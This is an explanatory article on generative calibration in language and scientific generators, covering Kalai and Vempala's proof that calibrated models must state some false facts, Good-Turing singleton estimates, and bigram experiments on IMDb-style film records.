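# Generative calibration: whether sampled outputs match real-world frequencies

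## What it means for a generator to be calibrated

A generator is calibrated when it produces particular outputs about as often as they occur in the real world. A generator here is any system that draws its outputs at random from a distribution, such as a language model, an image model, or a program that proposes protein structures. Suppose one person in ten in some population is left-handed. If a language model writes a thousand short biographies of people from that population, about a hundred should describe left-handers. Detecting a failure requires counting the left-handers across many biographies, because each biography may be plausible by itself.

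The idea comes from weather forecasting. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a long run of days on which a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of those days, and if the same agreement holds for days given other probabilities, such as 10% or 80%. If it rains on only 20% of the "30%" days, a listener might do best to read this forecaster's 30% as 20%. Checking calibration requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes, not the "true" probability of rain on a given day. A forecaster can easily be calibrated without skill. Where it rains on 30% of days in the long run, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Calibration is therefore only a minimum requirement, which is how Dawid treated it.

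A generator's probabilities show only in how often it produces each output over many draws, so testing its calibration means comparing sampling frequencies, rather than stated probabilities, with real-world frequencies. Much of the literature on language models still uses the older notion of calibration, which is whether a model's probability for an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, judged that notion insufficient for assessing a whole distribution of samples.

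### How a language model produces samples

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the draw is "all", the next distribution gives 0.77 to "the", so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole document gives the probability of that document, so a model that predicts the next token also defines a probability distribution over all possible documents.

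Operators often adjust a model's probabilities before sampling from them. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that unadjusted sampling picks them often enough to produce strange sentences. The usual remedy is to divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the top word has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and at 100 all four words have a probability of about 0.25. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and so returns the same text for the same input. Any temperature other than 1 changes how often each output appears, so a model whose frequencies are right at one temperature will usually have them wrong at another.

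A model's probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each error. Developers then turn the resulting base model into an assistant through post-training. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on worked examples of requests and responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model toward the chosen one. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching how often things appear in its text, whereas the preference and reinforcement stages reward the better response regardless of how common it is.

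Pretraining lowers the log loss (also called cross-entropy), which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a token given probability 0.44 has a loss of 1.2 bits and one given 0.08 has a loss of 3.6 bits. Even a predictor that knew every true probability would have some loss, because the text is uncertain. That unavoidable loss is the entropy of the source, and its average per token is the entropy rate. Log loss can reach the entropy only if the model's distribution equals the true one, and the excess above it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Comparing a model's log loss on human text with the entropy of its own writing is one way to detect drift in long passages.

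Total variation distance is a more direct measure for sampling frequencies. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences over single outcomes, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It can disagree sharply with log loss. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) imagine a generator that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise writes documents as an ordinary model would. Every ordinary document becomes a hundred times less probable, which adds at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to the loss on a document. This is tiny compared with the entropy of a long document, but 99% of the samples are useless, and the total variation distance from the ordinary model is about 0.99.

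### The grouping definition

Kalai and Vempala extended Dawid's test to generators to prove that a calibrated model must state some false facts, though the definition doesn't depend on that proof. They group all possible outputs by the probability the generator gives them, then replace the true probabilities within each group by their average. Miscalibration is the total variation distance between this averaged distribution and the generator's distribution, and the generator is calibrated if the distance is zero. Each group corresponds to the days on which a forecaster says "30%". Outputs that the generator produces with probability z should, on average, have true probability z.

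A spinner lands on red with probability 0.4, blue with 0.2, green with 0.3 and yellow with 0.1. A generator meant to imitate it produces red and blue with probability 0.3 each, and green and yellow with probability 0.2 each. Colours that the generator gives the same probability form a group. The true probabilities average (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3 for red and blue, and (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 for green and yellow. Both averages equal the generator's probabilities, so the generator is calibrated and its miscalibration is 0.

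The generator's probability for each of the four colours is nonetheless off by 0.1. Half the sum of these errors is the total variation distance from the truth, 0.2. This gap appears when red and green are combined, since they make up 70% of real spins but 50% of the generator's output. Matching the true probability of every output is a stricter requirement than calibration.

A uniform generator, which gives each colour a probability of 0.25, is calibrated even though it contains no information about the spinner. All the colours fall into a single group, and their true average probability is also 0.25. This generator is the counterpart of the forecaster who says 30% every morning. The table compares these generators with an exact copy of the spinner and with the example's generator sampled at temperature 0.5 (treating each colour as one token).

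| Generator | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | Miscalibration | Total variation distance from truth | Log loss, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Example generator | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Example generator at temperature 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

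Lowering the temperature breaks the calibration. Red and blue now make up 69% of the output against a true 60%, and the difference of 0.09 is the miscalibration. In general, if p(B) is the true probability of a group B and g(B) the generator's,

miscalibration = ½ × the sum over all groups of |p(B) − g(B)|.

Errors inside a group cancel in this sum, which is why miscalibration can never exceed the total variation distance and is often smaller.

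Calibration is a weak property, which makes it useful for theory. A learner with limited data is unlikely to find the exact distribution, but it can always reach low miscalibration, if necessary by spreading its output evenly. A theorem about calibrated generators therefore covers a wide class of models, good and bad.

The strictness of the test depends on how outputs are grouped, so a miscalibration figure means little without the binning that produced it. A real model rarely gives two outputs the same probability. If all its probabilities differ, every group has one member, and the model is calibrated only if it matches the true distribution exactly. Kalai and Vempala therefore also define a version with a limited number of bins, each holding neighbouring probabilities and a roughly equal share of the generator's output. Using too few bins also distorts the measure. With only one bin, the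 averaged truth is the uniform distribution, and even the exact copy of the spinner would score a miscalibration of 0.2.

### What counts as one output

Each of the spinner's four outcomes has only one name, but a language model can word the same fact in many ways, so the probabilities of single tokens do not determine how often it states that fact. Kalai and Vempala give the example of trigram models, an old kind that predicts each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated token by token, but they mostly write gibberish. The definition above therefore applies to pieces of information, with the probabilities of all wordings of a fact added together.

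In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) show how to combine different wordings of the same answer to a short question. A model might give the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", each with a different first token. The researchers draw many answers at temperature 1, use a second language model to reduce each one to a short standard form, and count them. They treat the most common answer's share as the model's confidence, then check whether that answer is right 70% of the time among questions where its share is 70%. This is closer to Dawid's forecaster than to the spinner, because it groups questions by confidence and checks them against correct answers, whereas Kalai and Vempala group outputs and check them against frequencies. Free-running text has no such convenient reduction, and Kalai and Vempala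 concede that their quantity may be intractable to measure there.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) uses the term "generative calibration" for an unrelated method. It applies to a language model that sorts texts into categories after seeing a few labelled examples in its prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. Such a classifier tends to favour one label. To correct this bias, the method has the model generate a hundred new reviews, averages the label probabilities over them, and divides later predictions by that average. The generated reviews are used only to help the model label existing texts accurately.

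### Three targets

The "true" probabilities in the definition depend on which distribution the model is meant to match. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose diagnosing failures of this kind by asking which distribution the model produces and which it should match. Studies of generators use three kinds of target. The target may be the frequencies in the training text. It may be frequencies in the world, as when a model simulates voters or describes the people in some occupation. Or it may be a distribution named in the request, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time.

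Frequencies in text differ from those in the world because people write down what is worth saying. Linguists call this reporting bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which people do constantly but seldom mention. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that "yellow banana" is less likely in text than "green banana", so a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would misrepresent how often bananas are yellow. Text is still some guide to reality. An older study by Keller and Lapata, cited in the coreference paper, found a rank correlation of 0.6 between the probabilities of common word pairs on the web and people's judgements of their plausibility.

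The frequencies a generator should match depend on what the surrounding text implies. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) considers a passage about someone who tosses a coin. If the passage establishes that this person always reports the result, the probabilities of the next words should follow the coin's bias. If it does not, people may mention some results more often than others, and a good model of text should reproduce that skew. A user who reads the chance of an event off a model's token probabilities assumes there is no such skew.

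A user's request can conflict with both of the other targets. Hu and colleagues note that people asked for a random number from 1 to 10 favour 7, so a model that matches human habits will fail a user who wants all ten numbers equally often. Tests of random-number generation therefore use the uniform distribution as their standard. A user may also want a distribution that doesn't occur in reality, such as practice cases in which a rare disease appears as often as a common one.

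The problem extends beyond text. According to *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025), protein generators produce helices and strands, two common structural elements, at frequencies atypical of natural proteins. The causes it lists include unbalanced training data, low-temperature sampling and fine-tuning on preferences. The target in this case is the frequencies found in nature. *Calibrating Generative Flows through Regional Probability Matching* (2026) covers scientific generators whose users may want a different target. They can weight the samples so that the prescribed population differs from the one in the data, which is useful when the rare states are the informative ones. A generator that matched this prescribed population would be deliberately miscalibrated against its own training set.

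## The proof that calibrated models state false facts

A calibrated language model will state some false facts even if all its training text is true. Kalai and Vempala proved this in a 2023 paper, which they presented at the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing in 2024. Their theorem sets a minimum for a model's hallucination rate, the share of its outputs that are plausible but false. The minimum depends mainly on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text.

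The paper's main example is a post about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat such a sentence as likely, and after "tuna" it should offer both "sandwich" and "salad". But if a program samples whole sentences from the same probabilities, most of those sentences would describe lunches that never happened.

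Kalai and Vempala call the lunch an arbitrary fact because no rule determines who ate what, when, where and why, so a learner who hasn't read the post can't work it out. The theorem applies only to arbitrary facts, and not to systematic ones, which follow from rules that a learner can pick up from other examples. A model that has learned to compare numbers can get 572 < 120,523 right even if that inequality never appeared in its training text.

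### Estimating how much the training text missed

The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the same source states a fact absent from the training text. It weights facts by how often they come up, so one popular fact can count for more than a thousand obscure ones.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the problem as drawing a sample of coloured balls from an urn and estimating the chance that the next ball has a new colour, known as the missing mass. The colour frequencies in the sample can't be used directly as the estimate, because they add up to 100% and leave no probability for colours that haven't appeared. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, and Good published their solution in 1953. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match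 problem* (2023), biologists now use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes they must sequence to account for a given share of genetic variation.

Good and Turing's estimate is the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of documents. Suppose a sample contains ten posts about lunch. Four describe the same lunch, three describe another, and the last three each describe a lunch that no other post mentions. The singleton rate is 3/10, so the next post has an estimated 30% chance of describing a new lunch.

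This works because all ten posts came from the same source, so one removed at random can be treated as a new post arriving after the other nine. Its lunch is absent from those nine only if it was a singleton, which has a chance of 3/10. On average, then, the singleton rate among n documents equals the missing mass after n − 1 documents.

The one extra document makes little difference. A fact that each document states with probability p is absent from all n documents with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. It contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected singleton rate. These contributions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a rare fact. Across all facts, the expected singleton rate exceeds the expected missing mass by at most 1/n, whatever the distribution.

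The estimate can still be off for a particular sample. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) notes that the missing mass and its estimate both stay close to their averages. Kalai and Vempala use an earlier result that the two differ by at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million documents and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.7 percentage points.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem starts with a source, which is a probability distribution over documents. A learning algorithm receives n documents drawn independently from it and returns a model, which then generates text without a prompt. The algorithm can be anything, so the result doesn't depend on how today's neural networks are designed. Kalai and Vempala also assign a probability to each of many possible worlds, which differ in which facts are true and how often the source states each one. The theorem's guarantee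 covers the random choice of both the world and the training documents.

Each document contains at most one fact. This lets the proof treat a model as a distribution over facts.

In the proof, the training data contain no errors, and every fact has some chance of appearing in the source. Real training text is much worse. These assumptions make the model's task easier, so bad data can't explain any falsehoods the model still produces.

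False statements greatly outnumber facts. Alexa Wilkins ate one lunch last Tuesday, but different combinations of foods, places and reasons give a huge number of lunches that she didn't eat. The number s measures this imbalance, with at most e^(−s) times as many facts as falsehoods. A million falsehoods per fact corresponds to an s of about 13.8.

Finally, the training data must give no hint about which unseen statements are true. Given the data, every unseen statement must be equally likely to be a fact, a condition called regular facts. Every unseen statement must also have the same expected frequency in the source, which is called regular probabilities. Some facts can still be much more common than others, as long as nobody can tell in advance which statements will be common. For example, both conditions hold if a set of facts is picked at random and put in random order, with the tenth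 a tenth as common as the first. Word frequencies in real text follow a similar pattern.

### The bound

Under these assumptions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

The table defines the terms and gives values for a worked example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Share of the model's outputs that are false | at least 0.17 |
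| Singleton rate | Facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n | 0.20 |
| Miscalibration | Total variation distance between the model and the truth averaged within groups of similar model probability | 0.02 |
| s | Size of the imbalance between falsehoods and facts | 13.8 (a million falsehoods per fact) |
| δ | Largest allowed chance that the bound fails | 0.01 |
| n | Number of training documents | 1,000,000 |
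| e and ln | The constant 2.718… and the natural logarithm | |

The term 3e^(−s)/δ comes to 0.0003 and the square root to 0.0062. The floor is therefore 0.20 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 = 0.1735. With 99% confidence, at least 17% of this model's outputs are false.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) judged the last two terms negligible for realistic amounts of data. They are negligible in this example, but they can matter in others. With only 10,000 documents, the square root grows to 0.062 and the floor falls to about 12%. With a thousand falsehoods per fact instead of a million, the term containing s rises to 0.3, which exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound guarantees nothing. In that case, accepting a 10% chance of failure would bring the floor back to about 14%.

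The theorem has the same weakness for birthdays, which are arbitrary facts but have only 364 wrong dates for each right one (ignoring leap years). At δ = 0.01 the imbalance term is then 0.82, and the theorem gives no lower bound. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) closed this gap with a later bound for questions and answers, where having only 364 wrong dates lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

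Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that gives each kind of fact its own floor, based on that kind's singleton rate and miscalibration. The same model can therefore have a high floor for lunches and none for capital cities. Splitting the facts in the worked example into ten kinds would lower the floor for a given kind by less than half a percentage point, if that kind kept the same singleton rate and miscalibration.

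### How the proof works

The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give unseen statements roughly the missing mass. Suppose the missing mass is 0.20. The grouping definition of calibration from the previous section sorts statements by the probability the model gives them and requires the model's total probability for each group to match the true total. If every group contained only seen or only unseen statements, the model would give the unseen ones a total probability of exactly 0.20.

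When a group mixes seen and unseen statements, averaging the truth within it can shift some probability from the unseen statements to the seen ones. Each seen statement can gain at most the average true probability of the unseen statements in its group. Under regular probabilities, this average is expected to be tiny, because the missing mass is spread over an enormous number of unseen statements and the model cannot gather the common ones into one group. Summed over all the seen facts, the expected loss of probability from unseen statements is at most e^(−s), or one in a million in the example. Miscalibration can take away another 0.02, which leaves about 0.18 of the model's output on unseen statements.

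Almost all of that 0.18 must fall on false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, give a short version of the argument. Every unseen statement has the same chance of being true. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of unseen facts, which can't be larger than the total number of facts. So the chance for each statement is at most the number of facts divided by the number of unseen statements, which is less than one in a million here. The expected share of the 0.18 that falls on true statements is the same whether the model puts it all on one unseen statement or spreads it over billions.

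The last step uses Markov's inequality to turn these averages into a guarantee. By that inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The sum of the two losses averages at most 2e^(−s), so setting c to 3/(2δ) gives the term 3e^(−s)/δ, with a failure probability of at most 2δ/3. The remaining δ/3 covers the possibility that the singleton rate overestimates the missing mass by more than √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

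The theorem gives a useful bound only for models with low miscalibration, and Kalai and colleagues offer a reason to expect this after pretraining. Suppose the statements to which a model assigns a probability above some threshold make up 50% of its output but 60% of the source. Raising all their probabilities by a common factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the log loss. Training that minimises log loss should therefore remove the gap, as long as the model is flexible enough to adjust in this way. This argument covers one threshold at a time, while the theorem requires agreement across all the groups at once, so the argument supports the assumption but does not fully establish it. The argument also applies only to base models. Kalai and Vempala stress that they have not shown hallucination to be inevitable, since post-training can reduce it by giving up some calibration.

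### Why the floor cannot be much higher

Kalai and Vempala also prove that no higher general floor exists, apart from small corrections. They describe a generator that memorises the training facts and computes the singleton rate. If that rate is 0.20, the generator outputs an unseen statement 20% of the time and a training fact the other 80%, choosing uniformly at random in each case. It therefore has at most two groups of equally probable statements.

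The generator's hallucination rate is at most 20%, because it makes false statements only when it picks an unseen statement. Its miscalibration is at most the gap between the singleton rate and the missing mass. With a million documents, that gap is below 0.0073 with 99% probability. If the miscalibration is 0.0073, the theorem's lower bound on this generator's hallucination rate is about 19%, just below the 20% upper bound.

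The paper concedes that the generator is inefficient and a poor language model. Its only purpose is to show that calibration alone doesn't force a hallucination rate above the singleton rate. Calibration doesn't prevent a higher rate either. A generator that picks uniformly from all possible statements, true and false, is perfectly calibrated, yet nearly everything it produces is false. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how often a particular calibrated model will hallucinate.

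### Errors the theorem does not explain

Models make arithmetic mistakes, but the theorem does not imply that they must. A model can learn the rules of arithmetic from examples, so a wrong sum on a new problem comes from a poorly learned rule or a limit of the model's design. Kalai and Vempala note that many people would call this a reasoning error rather than a hallucination.

Invented references are a more surprising exception, because they are among the best-known hallucinations. In 2023, a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited nonexistent cases. Kalai and Vempala still expect the floor for books and articles to be low. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on the author's CV, an institution's website and several indexes. Few titles should therefore be singletons, except those published in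 the last day or so. By contrast, half of all posts about lunch might describe something that no other post mentions, which would put the floor for lunches near 50%.

Something else must cause the false references. The paper suggests limited capacity as one possible cause. A model may have more parameters than there are articles, but it also needs those parameters to store many other kinds of information. If limited capacity is the cause, looking up titles in a database should help, even if the database contains only what was already in the training text.

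Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a training set that covers much of the web, because many quantities follow power laws, in which a constant fraction of items appears just once however large the sample grows. Public meeting notes, for example, are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats. They also point out that developers remove duplicates from training text, which makes the singleton rate harder to interpret. Good and Turing's estimate relies on independent draws, and deleting repeated documents can turn a common fact into a singleton without making any other fact less visible. In a heavily deduplicated corpus, the singleton rate could therefore be well above the missing mass.

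The theorem also leaves out prompts, apart from a fixed opening such as "Document:". A prompt can raise or lower the hallucination rate. If it contains all the relevant facts, the model may not need to invent any. When a model summarises a document, for instance, one can check the summary against the original and discard it if it adds false details. A prompt can also make a true answer almost impossible. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins by announcing the names of the 15 Elves of San Salami, who don't exist. In training text, writers rarely break off such a sentence to say they don't know the names, so a model that imitates the text will probably supply some.

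### Can a model guess unseen facts?

The proof depends most heavily on the assumption that the training data gives no clues about the unseen facts. Real lunches don't fully satisfy this assumption. If someone eats the same sandwich in the same café every day, a model that learns the habit can correctly describe a lunch that no post mentioned. Kalai and Vempala accept this and exclude such people's lunches from the facts the theorem covers.

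Another version of the proof allows for mild predictability. An unseen statement can be up to r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement, and up to r times as frequent in expectation. This multiplies the imbalance term by r. In the worked example, an r of 100 lowers the floor from 17% to 14%, and an r of 1,000 removes it.

For ordinary lunches, r can be small. If each person eats one lunch a day, the post about the tuna sandwich rules out every other lunch for Alexa Wilkins last Tuesday, which makes the remaining unseen statements slightly more likely. Kalai and Vempala give only a worst-case value for r, the number of people times the number of days, which would apply if the training text covered every lunch but one. If the text covered half of all lunches, and people chose their food and restaurants at random, r would be about 2 and the floor would hardly change.

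Without the assumption about expected frequencies, Kalai and Vempala can prove only a weaker bound, in which the imbalance term is multiplied by the number of training documents. In the worked example, the term would then be 300, making the bound useless. Reducing the term to 0.01 would require about 30 billion falsehoods per fact. Das and Srivastava point out that the weaker bound might lead people to hope that enough data could eliminate hallucination. They later removed the dependence on the number of documents with a different argument.

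Science is a harder case, because researchers often have good reasons to think one untested idea more promising than another. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show that a model will almost never state a new truth under the original assumptions, where every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and nearly all are false. In the worked example, the expected rate is at most about once in a million outputs.

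They replace the assumption with one that divides unseen statements into two parts. A small "frontier" contains candidates that the training data make plausible, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The rest remain as unpredictable as in the original theorem. Within the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries (true unseen statements) to falsehoods lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model will produce, on average, one falsehood for each discovery. A model that put 18% of its output on such candidates, and none on other unseen statements, would hallucinate about 9% of the time instead of 18%. If each candidate had a 90% chance of being true, the rate would fall to about 2%.

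To test whether singletons help models make discoveries, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on data about crystalline materials. They varied the share of singletons from 0 to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed. The models were then given the elements, desired properties and partial crystal descriptions of materials that first appeared in a later version of the database, and had to give their exact formulas. Models trained on more singletons got more formulas right. The same happened in a genomics task, where the models had to find a single change to a DNA sequence that would produce a specified pattern of activity in three cell types.

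To test whether variety in the training data explained this result, the researchers built training sets with 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements and varied only how many combinations appeared once. Discoveries still increased with the share of combinations that appeared once. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same version of the database as its training data, false answers increased along with correct ones.

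These experiments show that models can sometimes infer unseen scientific facts, contrary to the original assumption, but they don't measure the theorem's floor. The singletons in the materials task were combinations of elements that appeared once, and one combination can include several materials. In the genomics task, the singletons were DNA sequences without a close match in the training set. The models also answered detailed prompts. The values of α and β, which determine how many guesses will be false, are hard to estimate.

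*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) examines a related question, what a learner must know in advance to avoid falsehoods, without assuming calibration. In its simplest example, a learner has to choose between a model that produces only facts and one that produces only falsehoods. The training data consist of true statements that neither model would produce, so they don't show which model to choose. For any learning method, there is therefore a version of the problem in which it picks the wrong model at least half the time, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. The paper proves a similar result for a less artificial case, in which the training data overlap with what the models produce.

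Prior knowledge about the facts can solve the problem. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid hallucination and still go beyond its training examples if the set of true statements belongs to a known family with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection of statements that the family can divide into true and false in every possible way. If it is finite, then in any larger collection the truth of some statements constrains the truth of others. The result requires that the learner be free to construct a new model; a learner restricted to a fixed list of models may still fail. The result sharpens the distinction between systematic facts, such as arithmetic, which have structure a learner can exploit, and arbitrary facts, such as a list of unrelated lunches, which have almost none.

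### What counts as a fact

In the theorem, a fact is any statement that has some chance of appearing in the source. Das and Srivastava observe that this definition doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. If the source is Wikipedia, a model hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true, while an error in Wikipedia counts as a fact.

Kalai and Vempala had already explained in their original paper that they adopted this definition to simplify the notation, and that defining the facts separately wouldn't change their results. The structure of the proof supports this. It requires that true statements be a tiny minority of the unseen ones and that the training data not indicate which they are. Both conditions could hold for facts about the world that Wikipedia happens to omit. If the source contains errors, a model that repeats them hallucinates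 more often, so the lower bound still holds. The second condition is harder to meet, because general knowledge lets people infer many true statements that no encyclopedia includes, such as that a particular mayor has eaten breakfast.

Some researchers define a hallucination as any statement without support in the training data, whether or not it is false. Kalai and colleagues note that their later bound also covers this definition. If the training data contain no errors, they can't support a false statement, so every false statement is also a hallucination under this definition.

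The assumption of one fact per document is harder to defend. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that facts overlap. For example, if Alexa Wilkins ate at Salumeria last Tuesday, then she has eaten there at some point, and a model could state this second fact correctly even if no document did. They also acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when each document contains several facts, so the true minimum hallucination rate could be lower than their theorem implies.

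## Testing the bound with film facts

Checking the theorem on a commercial language model would require a list of every true statement in its source and how often each occurs, which nobody has. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns instead built a small world in which they controlled both the true statements and their frequencies. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, and the latest, from February 2026, report different tests on language models.

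The first version of the test used 20,000 film records from IMDb, an online film database. Each record has six entries in a fixed order: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A generated record counts as true only if all six entries match a single record on the list.

The researchers then made some films more common than others. They drew a random number of copies for each record, put all the copies into a pool, and drew 5,000 training records from it with replacement. They tried four distributions for the copy counts. Gaussian and Poisson counts cluster around an average, which allows only a narrow range of singleton rates. Pareto and Zipf counts have long tails, so a few films can have far more copies than the rest. In a Pareto distribution that starts at 1, the chance that a count exceeds x is x^(−γ). With γ = 1, about 10% of films have more than ten copies, and with γ = 2 only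 1% do. A low γ fills the training set with repeats of popular films and leaves few singletons.

### How a bigram model invents a record

A bigram model predicts each entry from the one just before it. It is a table of how often each actor came first in a record, how often each co-star followed that actor, and so on. To generate a record, a program draws a first actor in proportion to these counts, then a co-star from those who followed that actor, and continues this way until it draws the year.

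Suppose the training set contains only two records:

- Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya, *Dune: Part Two*, Denis Villeneuve, science fiction, 2024
- Amy Adams, Jeremy Renner, *Arrival*, Denis Villeneuve, science fiction, 2016

Half of the generated records start with Chalamet, followed by *Dune: Part Two* and "science fiction". The next entry, the year, depends only on the genre, so the model picks 2024 or 2016 with equal probability. A quarter of the generated records therefore have the wrong year, 2016, for *Dune: Part Two*, and another quarter have the wrong year, 2024, for *Arrival*. In total, half of the records are false, even though every pair of neighbouring entries comes from a true record.

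Miao and Kearns generated as many records as they had used for training and checked each one against the full list of true records. A generated record would count as true even if it was missing from the training set, but the model could produce such a record only by recombining entries it had seen.

### More singletons, more false records

In the latest version, which used 10,000 training records, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. Trigram models, which predict each entry from the previous two, showed the same pattern. Models that use more previous entries memorise more of each record and hallucinate less.

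A slope of one half is compatible with the theorem if miscalibration is high enough. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires miscalibration of at least 0.44 when the singleton rate is 100% and the hallucination rate is 50%. Miscalibration rose with the singleton rate in these models.

The experiment supports the direction of the effect better than the size of the floor. Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality. When they treated it as an equation, the weights on singleton rate and miscalibration varied considerably with the model's type and capacity and with the data.

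They also proposed a way to estimate the bound when the true frequencies are unknown. It compares the share of training records in each probability group with the share of the model's output in that group. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between these shares gives a term √(D/2), which replaces miscalibration in the bound. The estimate also includes an allowance for sampling error, which is about 0.085 for 10,000 records and 200 groups. In the film experiments, D rose and fell with the true miscalibration.

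This substitute fails for a model that repeats its training records at their training frequencies. D is then zero, so the new bound puts the hallucination rate near the singleton rate, even though the model never produces a false record. The model's true miscalibration is high because it gives no probability to unseen films, but this miscalibration can't be detected by comparing the model with its training set.

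### Counting some records twice

In a second experiment, Miao and Kearns changed the model's calibration but kept the training set fixed, so the singleton rate stayed the same. They selected some training records and added one to every count those records had contributed to, as if those records had appeared twice in the training data.

The two-film example shows why this can help. If the *Dune* record counts twice, two-thirds of generated records start with Chalamet and two-thirds end in 2024. The table assumes both films are equally common in the true distribution.

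| Times the *Dune* record counts | Correct *Dune* records | Correct *Arrival* records | False records | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 11% | 44% | 0.44 |
| 11 | 84% | 1% | 15% | 0.49 |

False records become rarer because the model repeats one film more often. *Arrival* almost disappears from the output, although it is just as common in reality. Counting both records twice would restore the first row, since only the ratios between counts matter.

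The latest version reports that doubling 312 records, about 6% of a training set of 5,000, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, while miscalibration rose substantially. Hallucination fell most when the singleton rate was high, and both measures returned to their starting values as the doubled portion approached the whole training set. Das and Srivastava offer a simple explanation for this kind of result. Their analysis ties hallucination to the share of output outside the training data, and duplication reduces that share.

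The fall is surprisingly large. Doubling 312 of 5,000 records raises their share of the counts from 6% to about 12%. Even if every output that began from one of these records were true, and the others were false as often as before, a hallucination rate of 50% would fall only to about 44%. The first version's pseudocode describes the model's stored numbers as counts in one routine and as probabilities in another. Adding 1 to a probability would boost a record far more than adding 1 to a count, which might explain the size of the fall.

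Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues found a smaller effect in a later replication, reported in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). They used invented facts that each combined a person, a food and a place. They designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations as true, trained a bigram model on 200 samples and generated 3,000 statements. Repeating selected facts ten times each reduced hallucination only modestly, and hallucination did not fall steadily as they selected more facts. The experiment tested the effect of duplication rather than the bound, because there were only about 11 false statements for each true one, too few for the theorem to guarantee a minimum hallucination rate at any useful level of confidence.

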